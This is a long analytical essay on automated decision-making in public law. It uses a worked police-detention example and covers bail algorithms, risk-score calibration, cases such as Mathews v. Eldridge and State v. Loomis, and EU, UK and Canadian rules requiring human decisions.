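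A fault that software repeats in every case is easier to repair than the separate bad habits of several hundred officers, because one correction fixes it everywhere. The danger that one fault will harm many people is therefore mainly a reason to test software before using it and to keep checking its results. Neither that danger nor the irreversibility of some losses shows that a person must approve each case. Both call for an early check that catches mistakes, which could be a second source of data. A human reviewer is a good check only if she can tell wrong decisions from right ones.

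### Ten thousand arrests

Suppose that police at one station arrest 10,000 people over several years, and that 10 per cent of them would miss court if released. The station's tool flags 70 per cent of the people who would miss court and 20 per cent of those who would appear. An officer reviews every flagged case before anyone goes to a cell. A careful officer frees 30 per cent of the wrongly flagged and 10 per cent of the rightly flagged, while a careless one frees 10 per cent of both groups at random.

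| | Would miss court | Would appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the tool | 700 | 1,800 | 2,500 |
| Still held after careful review | 630 | 1,260 | 1,890 |
| Still held after random review | 630 | 1,620 | 2,250 |

Of the people the tool flags, 1,800, or 72 per cent, would have come to court. There are so many false positives because the tool wrongly flags 20 per cent of the people who would come to court, and they outnumber those who would not by nine to one.

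The careful officer spares 540 people a wrongful weekend in a cell and releases 70 who then miss court. The random officer also releases 70 who miss court but spares only 180. The careful review does more good than harm unless one missed court date is nearly eight times as bad as one wrongful weekend.

Random release might also seem worthwhile to someone who thinks a missed court date is only twice as bad as a wrongful weekend, since it spares more than two and a half people for each one who absconds. But the same ratio holds for everyone the tool flagged, so on that view the police should release all 2,500. If a missed court date is much worse than that, they should release none of them at random. Random review is therefore never the best policy. Careful review can be, because it changes who remains in the cells. Even then, two in three of the people still held would have appeared, so holding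 them makes sense only if a missed court date is more than twice as bad as a wrongful weekend. (This counts the weekends of the 630 who would have missed court as costing nothing, which is generous to the police.)

If each review takes ten minutes, the officer spends about 417 hours on the 2,500 files, or 46 minutes for each wrongful weekend prevented. Few people would consider that too much time. That judgment would change if real officers performed more like the random reviewer than the careful one, and only trials can establish whether they do.

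### When an extra check is worth having

American courts use a similar comparison, without the arithmetic, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what procedure the state owes someone. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it had tentatively concluded that he was no longer disabled. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. The agency stopped his payments anyway. He could have had a hearing later, but someone in his position would wait more than a year after losing the money for a final decision. He argued that he should get a hearing before his payments stopped.

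The Court considered three factors:

1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the US Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge on all three factors it weighed. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so a recipient who lost them was less likely to be destitute than the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. The decisions depended mostly on medical reports, and doctors could present their findings just as well in writing as at a hearing. If payments had to continue until a hearing, most recipients would ask for one, and the cost might fall on other claimants.

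Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called the first of these points speculative. Eldridge's family had lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. The majority gave little weight to such a case because it set procedures by the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That makes sense for a procedure that covers millions of people, but it can deny someone with unusually heavy losses a safeguard that would be worthwhile in their case. An agency could reduce this problem by offering an earlier hearing to anyone who would lose their home without the payments.

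The parties also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Among people who appealed after the agency had reconsidered their cases, 58.6 per cent won. Measured against all denials of benefits, the reversal rate was 12.2 per cent. Most of those reversals came during reconsideration, which typically took two months, and leaving them out reduced the figure to 3.3 per cent. A police force could similarly report that courts overturn only a few of its software's detentions, when most people had no reason to appeal because they were released within days.

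In the Friday-night case, the test supports review by the careful officer because a weekend in a cell is a serious loss that money cannot repair, most of the flagged people would have appeared, and the cost is modest. It doesn't support review by the random officer, who adds expense without distinguishing people who would have appeared from those who would not.

The test therefore doesn't favour humans as such. A team that included a physician had already reviewed Eldridge's case, as had a federal examiner after them. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whom Huq cites, objected that the Court treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedure. The test gives no weight to a man's wish to have a fellow citizen look at his case before locking him up. It is a good guide to the argument from error, but it doesn't address the argument from dignity.

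Huq adds that the Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a correct decision, even in death penalty cases. The Constitution requires a process that keeps the overall risk of error acceptably low. If machines make fewer mistakes than people, the argument from error favours machines.

### The New York bail simulation

The best-known evidence that machines decide better comes from bail hearings. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on cases heard in New York City between 2008 and 2013, using only information that judges had at the bail hearing. The model combined many small decision trees, each of which sorted defendants by simple questions about their records. The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the model's predictions had determined who was jailed before trial.

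In one simulation, the city could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same share of defendants, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer of them with no increase in crime. Violent crime also fell, and these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. If the results are roughly right, a rule that kept these decisions with judges would jail many people unnecessarily, which is the harm that the argument from error is meant to prevent.

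The main difficulty is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose two men have identical records. The judge releases one because his sister promises to drive him to court, but jails the other because he says he is leaving for Florida. The released man appears in court. A researcher who sees only their records might conclude that the jailed man would have appeared too, and that the judge made a mistake. Both headline figures depend on releasing some people whom judges jailed, so they would be too optimistic if judges often had good reasons for jailing them that the records left out.

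Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem by using New York's near-random assignment of cases, which meant that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the behaviour of those people after release is evidence about defendants of that kind. The method provides no such evidence about people whom every judge would have jailed.

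Judges may also care about outcomes other than the one the model predicts. A judge who jails a violent man may be right to do so even if he would certainly have come to court. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked several kinds of crime as well as racial disparities. These checks make it less likely that the judges were pursuing some other reasonable aim, though they cannot cover everything a judge might properly consider.

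Later work supports a narrower claim. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out the conditions under which researchers can tell that a decision-maker's predictions are systematically wrong given the available information. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make such mistakes about the risk of misconduct. Because this is a minimum, other judges may make them too, but the estimate does not show that a machine should replace every judge.

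An ordinary risk tool may not predict much better than an untrained person. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes Dressel and Farid's challenge to such tools. They showed 400 online participants short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. Participants were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts. The participants were reading summaries and were not deciding anyone's liberty, so the result is little evidence about judges. But it is a reason to test each tool instead of assuming that it will match the New York model.

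A police force could get better evidence by releasing a few flagged people at random. In the Friday-night example, the careless officer released 250 people, of whom 180 came to court. His review was useless, but the police would learn from his releases that about 72 per cent of flagged people would appear, which they could not learn by detaining everyone. The police would have to exclude anyone likely to hurt somebody from random release, so the result would cover only the remaining cases. This would probably exclude few of the people facing a weekend's detention over a minor theft.

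A state can also reduce wrongful detention without improving anyone's predictions. A later New York law let people arrested for nonviolent crimes go home without posting bail, regardless of their predicted risk. Yale Scientific reported an estimate that this could reduce the number of people held before trial by 43 per cent, about as much as the largest reduction in the simulation. The simulation predicted no rise in crime, while the estimate for the law did not rule one out. Still, the comparison shows that the number of people detained depends heavily on the choice to detain people at a given level of risk, which the legislature can change whether a judge or a machine assesses the risk.

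### What calibration means

People who defend risk scores often say that they are well calibrated. In statistics, a score is calibrated if the predicted risk matches what happens. Of the people whose score gives them a 28 per cent chance of missing court, 28 per cent should miss it. If *S* is the score and *Y* = 1 means that the person misses court, then for every score *s*,

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*.

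Calibration is valuable because it lets an official take a score at face value, but it does not make the resulting decisions accurate. In the Friday-night example, 28 per cent of the flagged people and 4 per cent of the rest would miss court. A tool that gave the two groups those scores would be perfectly calibrated, yet the police would still wrongly detain 1,800 people. A tool that gave all 10,000 people a score of 10 per cent would also be calibrated, but it would not help the officer decide whom to release.

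A calibrated score can also spread its mistakes unevenly. Suppose half the arrested people live north of a river and half live south, and the score is equally well calibrated in both districts.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Scored at 28 per cent and detained | 2,000 | 500 |
| Detained, but would have appeared | 1,440 | 360 |
| Scored at 4 per cent and released | 3,000 | 4,500 |
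| Released, and would appear | 2,880 | 4,320 |
| Share of those who would appear whom the police detain | 33% | 8% |

The tool treats a score of 28 per cent the same way on both sides of the river. But a northerner who would have come to court is more than four times as likely to spend the weekend in a cell as a southerner who would have come. This is because more northerners miss court, so the tool gives more of them the high score.

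The risk assessment tool COMPAS caused a dispute of this kind. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019) recounts an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the tool's overall error rate was similar for black and white defendants. But among defendants who were not arrested again, it classified black defendants as high-risk more often. Comparing overall accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

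According to Huq, research on bail tools shows that the common measures of false positives cannot all be equal at once. He regards this as a problem of equity more than accuracy, and says that returning to error-prone human decisions would not solve it. The example supports him, because if the careful officer reviewed everyone the tool flagged, the police would still detain 23 per cent of the northerners who would appear and 5 per cent of the southerners. Far fewer people would spend the weekend in detention, but northerners would still be more than four times as likely to do so. To change that, someone would have to find out why northerners miss court. If the last bus leaves before the hearings finish, moving the hearings would help more than a better score or a better reviewer.

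### A right to a better machine

Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. Under the right he proposes, a tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. It should also satisfy constitutional demands for due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves their exact requirements to later work. He thinks the law should encourage the state to improve bad machines instead of replacing them with people who may be just as flawed.

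The proposal's reference to industry standards is weak, because every company in an industry might sell poor tools. His essay for Psyche sets a stricter standard, requiring designers to justify their choices in light of the best available technology. An auditor or ombudsman would enforce the right by checking how many mistakes the tool makes, who suffers them, and whether its design was likely to produce them. Auditors of MiDAS could have found that most of its accusations were false without waiting for each accused person to complain.

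Psyche's essay gives two reasons for preferring audits to individual appeals. First, research going back to a 1954 work by the psychologist Paul Meehl suggests that adding human review to even simple statistical tools tends to produce more mistakes. Second, appeals correct mistakes in only one direction. When software estimated exam grades during the pandemic, students with low grades had a reason to appeal, but nobody would appeal a grade that was too high. If the software favoured wealthy schools, appeals would leave their students' inflated grades in place.

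The second reason is much less persuasive for detention. People the software wrongly releases will not complain either, but the police do not have to detain more of them to be fair to the people they wrongly held. Releasing one person does not cause another to be detained, whereas one student's inflated grade can take a place from another student because university places are limited.

MiDAS also complicates the first reason. Over the same period, human decision-makers working with the system wrongly found fraud about 44 per cent of the time, roughly half the rate of about 85 per cent for automated decisions. The human rate is still, as the essay says, not much better than a coin toss, and no agency should accuse people of fraud on such evidence. Because the humans may have handled different claims, the figures do not establish how much human involvement improved the results, but they do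 not support the idea that it made them worse.

A more basic limitation of a right to a well-calibrated machine is that even a perfectly calibrated tool would wrongly detain 1,800 people in the Friday-night example. An audit that found the tool working as designed would help none of them. Huq could reply that every system makes mistakes, including one run by judges. But if an officer with ten minutes can prevent some of those mistakes, the quality of the tool is not a good reason to do without her. Audits and individual checks are compatible, and her overrides would help the auditors. If she kept freeing people whose court notices had gone to an old address, the auditors would know which data to correct.

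Cary Coglianese, who proposed a right to human empathy, argues in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that people should ask whether the human "algorithms" behind official judgments work better than digital ones. If machines do better on the things that matter, he sees at least an initial reason not to give anyone a right to a worse human decision. He accepts that humans may still do better in unusual cases and in fundamental choices of value, but he expects that people may one day demand a right to have machines decide.

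His strongest example is delay. Some people now wait years for an agency to decide their case, and someone without an income may be worse off with a correct decision in two years than with a slightly less reliable one tomorrow. Counting only mistaken decisions would miss this. But speed is not equally valuable to everyone, since the man in the police station gains nothing from a quick order to detain him.

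### Release by machine, detention by human

This difference supports an asymmetric rule that requires a human only for decisions against the person. The ban on automatic rejections in *AllotNet* is one half of such a rule, and some border systems refer refusals to staff. In the Friday-night example, 7,500 people would go home at once, and officers would review only a quarter of the cases.

The rule fits the argument from error well because it puts human effort where a mistake is hardest to undo. It also avoids much of the delay that Coglianese complains about, since people with clear cases don't have to wait for an official. Unlike a general right to a human decision, it doesn't force people through a slower procedure to receive something they wanted.

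A mistaken release can also be grave. If software releases a man who then attacks his partner, she suffers irreversible harm because no human checked the case. The machine might still do better than a judge. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases by Richard Berk and colleagues, which found that using machine predictions could cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20 per cent to 10. But the rule should not assume that releases are harmless merely because the person released will not object. Where a third person is in danger, the police should test automatic release as strictly as automatic detention, or require a human decision for both.

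The rule's main weakness is delay when more cases need a human decision than staff can handle. Suppose a benefits agency's software approves clear applications immediately and sends 25 doubtful ones a day to staff, who can decide only 20. After 100 days, 500 applications will be waiting, and a new applicant whose case goes to staff will wait 25 days. The software has refused nobody, and a human will eventually decide each case, but some applicants may have no money for food while they wait.

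The harm done by waiting for a human decision depends on the person's situation in the meantime. Someone whose benefit continues during the review loses nothing when the reviewer is slow, and neither does a suspect who goes home until an officer approves his detention. Waiting is much worse for someone already in a cell. If software can grant parole but only a board can refuse it, a prisoner whom the software does not release stays in prison until the board reaches his case. A backlog then keeps him there just as a refusal would, even though nobody has decided to refuse him parole.

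Humanitarian aid poses a harder version of this problem because the money can run out. *AllotNet* reports that the 2025 humanitarian appeals received $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested. Its software ranks households using weights set by a person, who can overrule the result. But if the budget covers only the first 1,000 households, the one ranked 9,000th gets nothing even though the software never rejected it, so a mistake in ranking matters as much as a mistaken refusal. In a rural evaluation of a programme in Togo that ranked households using mobile-phone data, 53 per cent of those that should have qualified missed out. A person would have to examine a sample of households near the bottom of the ranking and move up those the software had ranked too low, because reviewing the top more carefully would not find them.

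Where the budget is not fixed, a deadline can protect people from the backlog. For example, a detainee is released if no officer has approved the detention by midnight, and provisional payments begin if no official has decided a benefit claim within four weeks. The agency then bears more of the consequences of employing too few reviewers. It also has a reason to hurry them, so the deadline would have to come with a daily limit on cases per reviewer.

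## Where the law requires a human decision

A deadline that frees a detainee unless an officer approves his detention resembles the long-standing law of arrest. Police can hold someone for a short time on their own authority, and then a judge must decide. Laws that deal expressly with automated decisions are newer and mostly weaker. Some require a person to make the decision, while others let software make it and give the person affected somebody to complain to.

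### Judges and custody officers

Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires the police to bring anyone they arrest on a criminal charge promptly before "a judge or other officer authorized by law to exercise judicial power". It also entitles anyone detained for any reason to have a court rule without delay on whether the detention is lawful. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains nearly the same two rules. The police must bring a criminal suspect to a judge even if he doesn't ask. But a court reviews other kinds of detention only if someone starts proceedings, so a migrant in a detention centre who doesn't know this may never see a judge.

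According to the UN Human Rights Committee, 48 hours is ordinarily enough time to bring a suspect to court. If police arrested the man in the Friday-night case at eleven and the court opened at nine on Monday, he would wait 58 hours, which would be a problem whether software or a person had decided to detain him. The European Court of Human Rights allows longer. In *Brogan v United Kingdom* (1988) it held that four days and six hours was too long, and it has since treated four days as the limit. Both time limits start when the police take him into custody. Neither the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights nor the European Convention on Human Rights expressly requires a human decision before his first night in a cell.

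In *Schiesser v Switzerland* (1979), the European Court held that the officer reviewing a detention must be independent of the executive and the parties, hear the detainee personally, weigh the reasons for and against detention, and have the power to release him. The UN Committee also requires the detainee to appear in person and the judge to decide whether detention is necessary in his individual circumstances. A judge who only read a risk score and signed the order would fail both tests, however accurate the score was.

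National law can require a person to decide sooner. In England, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 gives the decision to detain a suspect to a custody officer, normally a sergeant. After charging a suspect, the police can refuse bail only on listed grounds, such as the custody officer having reasonable grounds to believe the suspect will fail to appear in court. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), a terrorism arrest case, the House of Lords held that the arresting officer must personally suspect the person he arrests. A briefing from colleagues can supply the grounds for that suspicion, but an order from a superior cannot do so alone. By the same reasoning, an algorithm's risk score might help a custody officer form a belief, but an on-screen instruction to detain the suspect would not be enough.

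Older law also protects bodily integrity, though less directly. In *X v Finland* (2012), a hospital detained a woman and medicated her by force. Finnish law treated the detention order as permission to treat her, and she could not ask a court to rule on the medication. The European Court found a breach of her right to respect for private life. Doctors had made every decision about her treatment, so the Court was requiring that a second, independent person be able to stop it. That requirement would still apply if software replaced the doctors.

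*Goldberg v. Kelly* gives welfare recipients in the United States a comparable protection by requiring that their payments continue until they have had a hearing before an impartial decision-maker. A human therefore decides before they lose the income, whereas an arrested suspect gets a hearing only after being detained.

### Whether "judge" means a human

All of these rules seem to assume that the judge or official is a person, though, as Pasquale observed, no highest court has decided the point. The ordinary meaning of "judge or other officer" favours a human, since it describes somebody who holds an office. *Schiesser* also requires that officer to hear the detainee personally. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), which concerned the irregular appointment of judges, the European Court held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen for technical competence and moral integrity.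 Software might be competent, but it is hard to see how it could have moral integrity.

A lawyer for the police could reply that courts should consider the judge's function. The U.S. Supreme Court did so in *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), when it allowed court clerks with no legal training to issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances. The Court held that whoever issues a warrant must be neutral and detached, and able to decide whether there is probable cause. An independent court's software might one day pass that test for simple offences. It could also review the man's case at midnight on Friday, when no judge in his town will. The European Court has long treated its Convention as a "living instrument" whose meaning can change with social conditions, so the 1950 text does not settle the matter permanently.

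On the present texts and cases, "judge" means a human. The argument from purpose better supports giving detainees an additional, faster check by software than taking away the judge. Courts have mostly used the living-instrument doctrine to extend protection, and a detainee denied a hearing before a person would have less. *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, Yuval Shany's 2025 paper for the University of Oxford, warns against relying too heavily on courts and expert bodies to adapt old treaties to AI through interpretation.

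Recent legislation also calls for human decisions in court. According to a recital to the EU's AI Act, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own, AI can support judges, but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Italy's 2025 AI law, as Shany quotes it, lets courts use AI provided that the judge always remains responsible for the decision.

Interpreting every legal "decision" as one that a human must make can hurt the people this seems to protect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter offering to settle his debt for a lump sum that included interest. After he paid it, the tax office demanded more interest, and two of the three judges in the Federal Court agreed that he owed it. They held that a decision requires a mental process, and that no official had made up his mind to waive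 the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to take account of automation. His view was better, at least in this case, because an agency should not be able to disown its letter because a machine wrote it. A court could avoid the problem by requiring a human only for decisions against the person and holding the agency to whatever its software grants.

### Human decisions before a refusal

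Some newer laws require a person to decide before software's output can harm anyone. Several of the strictest concern travel.

Airlines flying into and out of the EU send passengers' booking details to national police units, whose software checks the details against databases and against profiles of terrorists and serious criminals. The directive behind this system requires staff to review every match individually, and forbids the authorities from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based on automated processing alone. The EU's Court of Justice tightened these rules in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). It noted that in 2018 and 2019 staff had found at least five out of every six matches to be wrong. It required governments to give reviewers clear criteria, and told the authorities to prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's result when the two differ.

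The Court also ruled out machine-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human intervention or review. It reasoned that nobody might be able to work out why such a system had picked out a passenger, who would then be unable to challenge the result. The Court therefore went beyond requiring a human reviewer and restricted the software she may use, so that she has a chance of understanding what she is checking.

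The EU's travel-authorisation system, ETIAS, lets software approve an application but requires a person to refuse one. The EU has scheduled it to start in the last quarter of 2026. Visitors who do not need a visa will apply online, and software will check their details against police and border databases, a watchlist, and a set of risk indicators. If nothing matches, the software grants the authorisation. If there is a match, staff at a central unit check that it concerns the applicant before a national unit handles the application manually. The regulation forbids the national unit from deciding automatically on the basis of a risk indicator and requires it to assess the applicant individually.

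These travellers have a firmer guarantee of a human decision than most people facing a more serious loss. Under the Covenant, a foreigner who is refused entry to a country hasn't lost freedom of movement. The EU's rule probably has more to do with the kind of evidence used than with the size of the loss, because officials can learn about people like the applicant from a risk indicator, but very little about the applicant herself.

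Canada's directive on automated decisions instead bases the requirement for a human decision on how serious the effects could be. Before a federal department uses software to make or support an administrative decision, it fills in a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At level one, the effects are typically brief and reversible. At level three they are difficult to reverse, and at level four they are irreversible. Software may decide alone at levels one and two, but at levels three and four a human must make the final decision and take part at specified points in the process.

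The scale can cover all four losses, but only when a federal department makes the decision, which excludes criminal courts and provincial welfare offices. Its weakness is that the department completes its own questionnaire. Officials who regard a stopped benefit as reversible, because they can repay it, may put the system at level two and let it stop payments without anyone's approval. A tenant could still lose her home before the arrears arrive. Requiring a human at the upper levels also does little to guarantee the time or independence needed under *Schiesser* and *Ligue des droits humains*.

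### A judge who must have other reasons

When software only advises a court, the law has to make sure that the judge really makes the decision. *State v. Loomis* (2016) is the leading American attempt to do this. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he refused probation and sent Loomis to prison for six years.

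Loomis objected to the use of other offenders' records and also argued that he could not challenge a score whose workings the company kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider them when assessing whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but the score cannot be the determinative factor. A judge who uses a score must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. The report that presents the score must contain warnings about its limits, including that the method is a trade secret, that the score describes groups of offenders, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders too high.

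Requiring independent reasons is a sensible answer to nominal review, because a judge can produce them only by looking at the case. But the requirement is easy to satisfy on paper. Almost every defendant who has pleaded guilty has a record or an offence that a judge can cite, and she may cite it sincerely after a high score has already changed her mind. The distinction between deciding whether to imprison someone and deciding whether he can safely stay out of prison is an even weaker safeguard. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court itself had trouble understanding how COMPAS worked, yet had refused to let the company file a brief explaining it. A warning about a tool is of limited use to a judge who can't tell how much it should lower her confidence in a particular score.

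### European bans and their exceptions

The best-known European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her to a similar degree. Stopping a welfare payment qualifies, as would a travel ban by an agency subject to the Regulation. Article 22 does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented.

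Of the three exceptions, only authorisation by law matters much to someone facing one of the four losses, since states do not usually stop benefits by contract or with the recipient's consent. It also has the weakest safeguards. The binding text guarantees human intervention where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, but a law authorising automated decisions need only include "suitable measures" to protect the person. In that case, human intervention is mentioned only in an explanatory recital.

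Germany has used this freedom. Its general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision where legislation permits it and the official would have had no discretion. Its code for social benefits is more permissive and allows a fully automated decision whenever there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. If the recipient reports relevant facts that the automated procedure would have missed, the agency must take them into account. This helps recipients who know which facts matter, but the code doesn't specify how an agency would learn that a case needs an official's attention if no official has looked at it.

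The words "based solely" are the hardest to interpret in Article 22. The Court of Justice read them broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it answered only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise Article 22 would apply to neither company, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank's decision would not have been automated. The woman also would not have got an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked.

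This reasoning could help people whose cases get only a nominal human review. Suppose a welfare office buys fraud scores from a contractor, and its clerks stop payments in 98 of every 100 cases with a high score. The office's reliance on the score could make the score itself the decision, so nobody would have to prove what each clerk was thinking. Shany would apply the same reasoning to any future human right, so that it covered recommendations that officials routinely follow. But the Court did not set a figure for drawing "strongly" on a score, and it left the German court to decide whether the bank had done so. Even if a score counts as a decision under Article 22, a statute can still authorise it.

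A separate Law Enforcement Directive covers criminal investigations. Its Article 11 requires EU states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The police cannot rely on consent, which is sensible because a suspect has little freedom to refuse.

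The Directive would therefore let a parliament authorise software to detain people overnight, as long as each person could ask for an officer to intervene. It does not require the officer to intervene before the person is locked up. A detainee's right to see a judge within a few days comes from the older human rights treaties, which contain no exception for automation.

### Supervising the machine under the AI Act

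The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes many systems used in policing, migration and the courts as high-risk, along with those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

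This describes a capable supervisor better than any other law discussed here, but it does not require the supervisor to decide anything. An agency could comply by putting trained staff on the loop, where they watch the software and step in when something looks wrong. Shany makes the same observation about automated decisions generally. The Act does not ban them, but it gives the individual a right to a clear explanation, after the loss, of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

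The Act also covers less software than Article 22 does. A recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the Act would probably not cover a police station's simple points system or a program that matched two sets of income figures, as Robodebt did.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match, for example by arresting someone or refusing them entry, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks make it less likely that one officer will simply agree with another. But EU or national law can drop the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Those are the uses in which a wrong match is most likely to deprive someone of liberty or movement. Even where the exception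 applies, the Act forbids the police to take an adverse decision based solely on such a match.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits. Software may still support a human's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The word "solely" again narrows the rule, so a police force that added one relevant fact to the profile might escape the ban. The Friday-night software would fall outside the ban because it predicts missed court dates, not crimes, though the ban might cover it in a country where missing court is an offence.

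Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the EU's institutions agreed in May on later dates. They completed the change in the summer. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to areas such as biometrics and migration, and the later one to AI built into products. The postponement covers the oversight duty and the two-person check. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* records that the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case also gets a new date.

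Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a wider simplification of digital law. The new text would set out when solely automated decisions "are allowed", whereas the current text gives people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Even if the three exceptions were only restated as three conditions, the change could matter, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and would have less reason to read conditions for permission that way.

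National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted the rewrite. An early compromise text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from June, again describes a right not to be subject to such decisions. It keeps one relaxation, which would let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This would matter to loan applicants, but hardly at all to someone whose benefits a state agency has stopped.

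White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council settled its position on 21 October 2026 and that talks can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own. Article 22 remains unchanged until those talks finish.

### Britain's permission with safeguards

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally allows an organisation to make a significant decision by solely automated means without relying on a contract, a statute or the person's consent. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For other decisions, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

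All of these safeguards can come after the decision, and none of them suspends it. A woman whose benefits stopped on the first of the month could ask for a human to review the decision on the second and still have no money on the tenth. The Act applies a similar scheme to the police, who may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Making the reconsideration compulsory is better than waiting for the person to ask.

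The Act has less effect on detention than this suggests, because it is a law about data and leaves other requirements in place. A custody officer must still have grounds for believing that the man will miss court before refusing him bail, and a judge must still see him. Basic income has no such protection, because social security legislation has expressly allowed computers to make benefit decisions since 1998, so long as an official is responsible for operating the computer. An agency can therefore stop someone's benefits without anyone considering the case.

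History explains this gap better than principle does. Parliament wrote the bail rules to control police officers, whose motives it had reason to distrust, and the benefits rules to handle millions of routine calculations. Many of those calculations need no judgment, but the statute does not distinguish between working out a pension increase and ending a destitute person's only income.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

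No treaty deals specifically with whether a human must decide to kill. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions comes fairly close, since it places its duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the drafters assumed that these would be people. A state could argue that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has planned the attack, even if the weapon picks its target an hour later.

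Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The group's working text has called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over such weapons. The wording leaves open how specific the human decision must be. A person who approves each target would meet the requirement, but a person who limits a weapon to one area for one hour and lets it select among the vehicles there might meet it too.

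The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a result. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The review conference has not yet met, and no state is under a treaty obligation written for these weapons, so people have weaker specific protection against automated killing than against an automated decision on a tourist's application to visit Spain.

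### Is a new human right emerging?

In *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), Shany argued that the right to a human decision was "well on its way" to recognition as a universal human right. He said human rights differ from ordinary legal rights because they belong to everyone, nobody can take them away, and they bind states. He thought new human rights usually win acceptance through moral arguments, an analysis of the problem they would solve, and broad political support.

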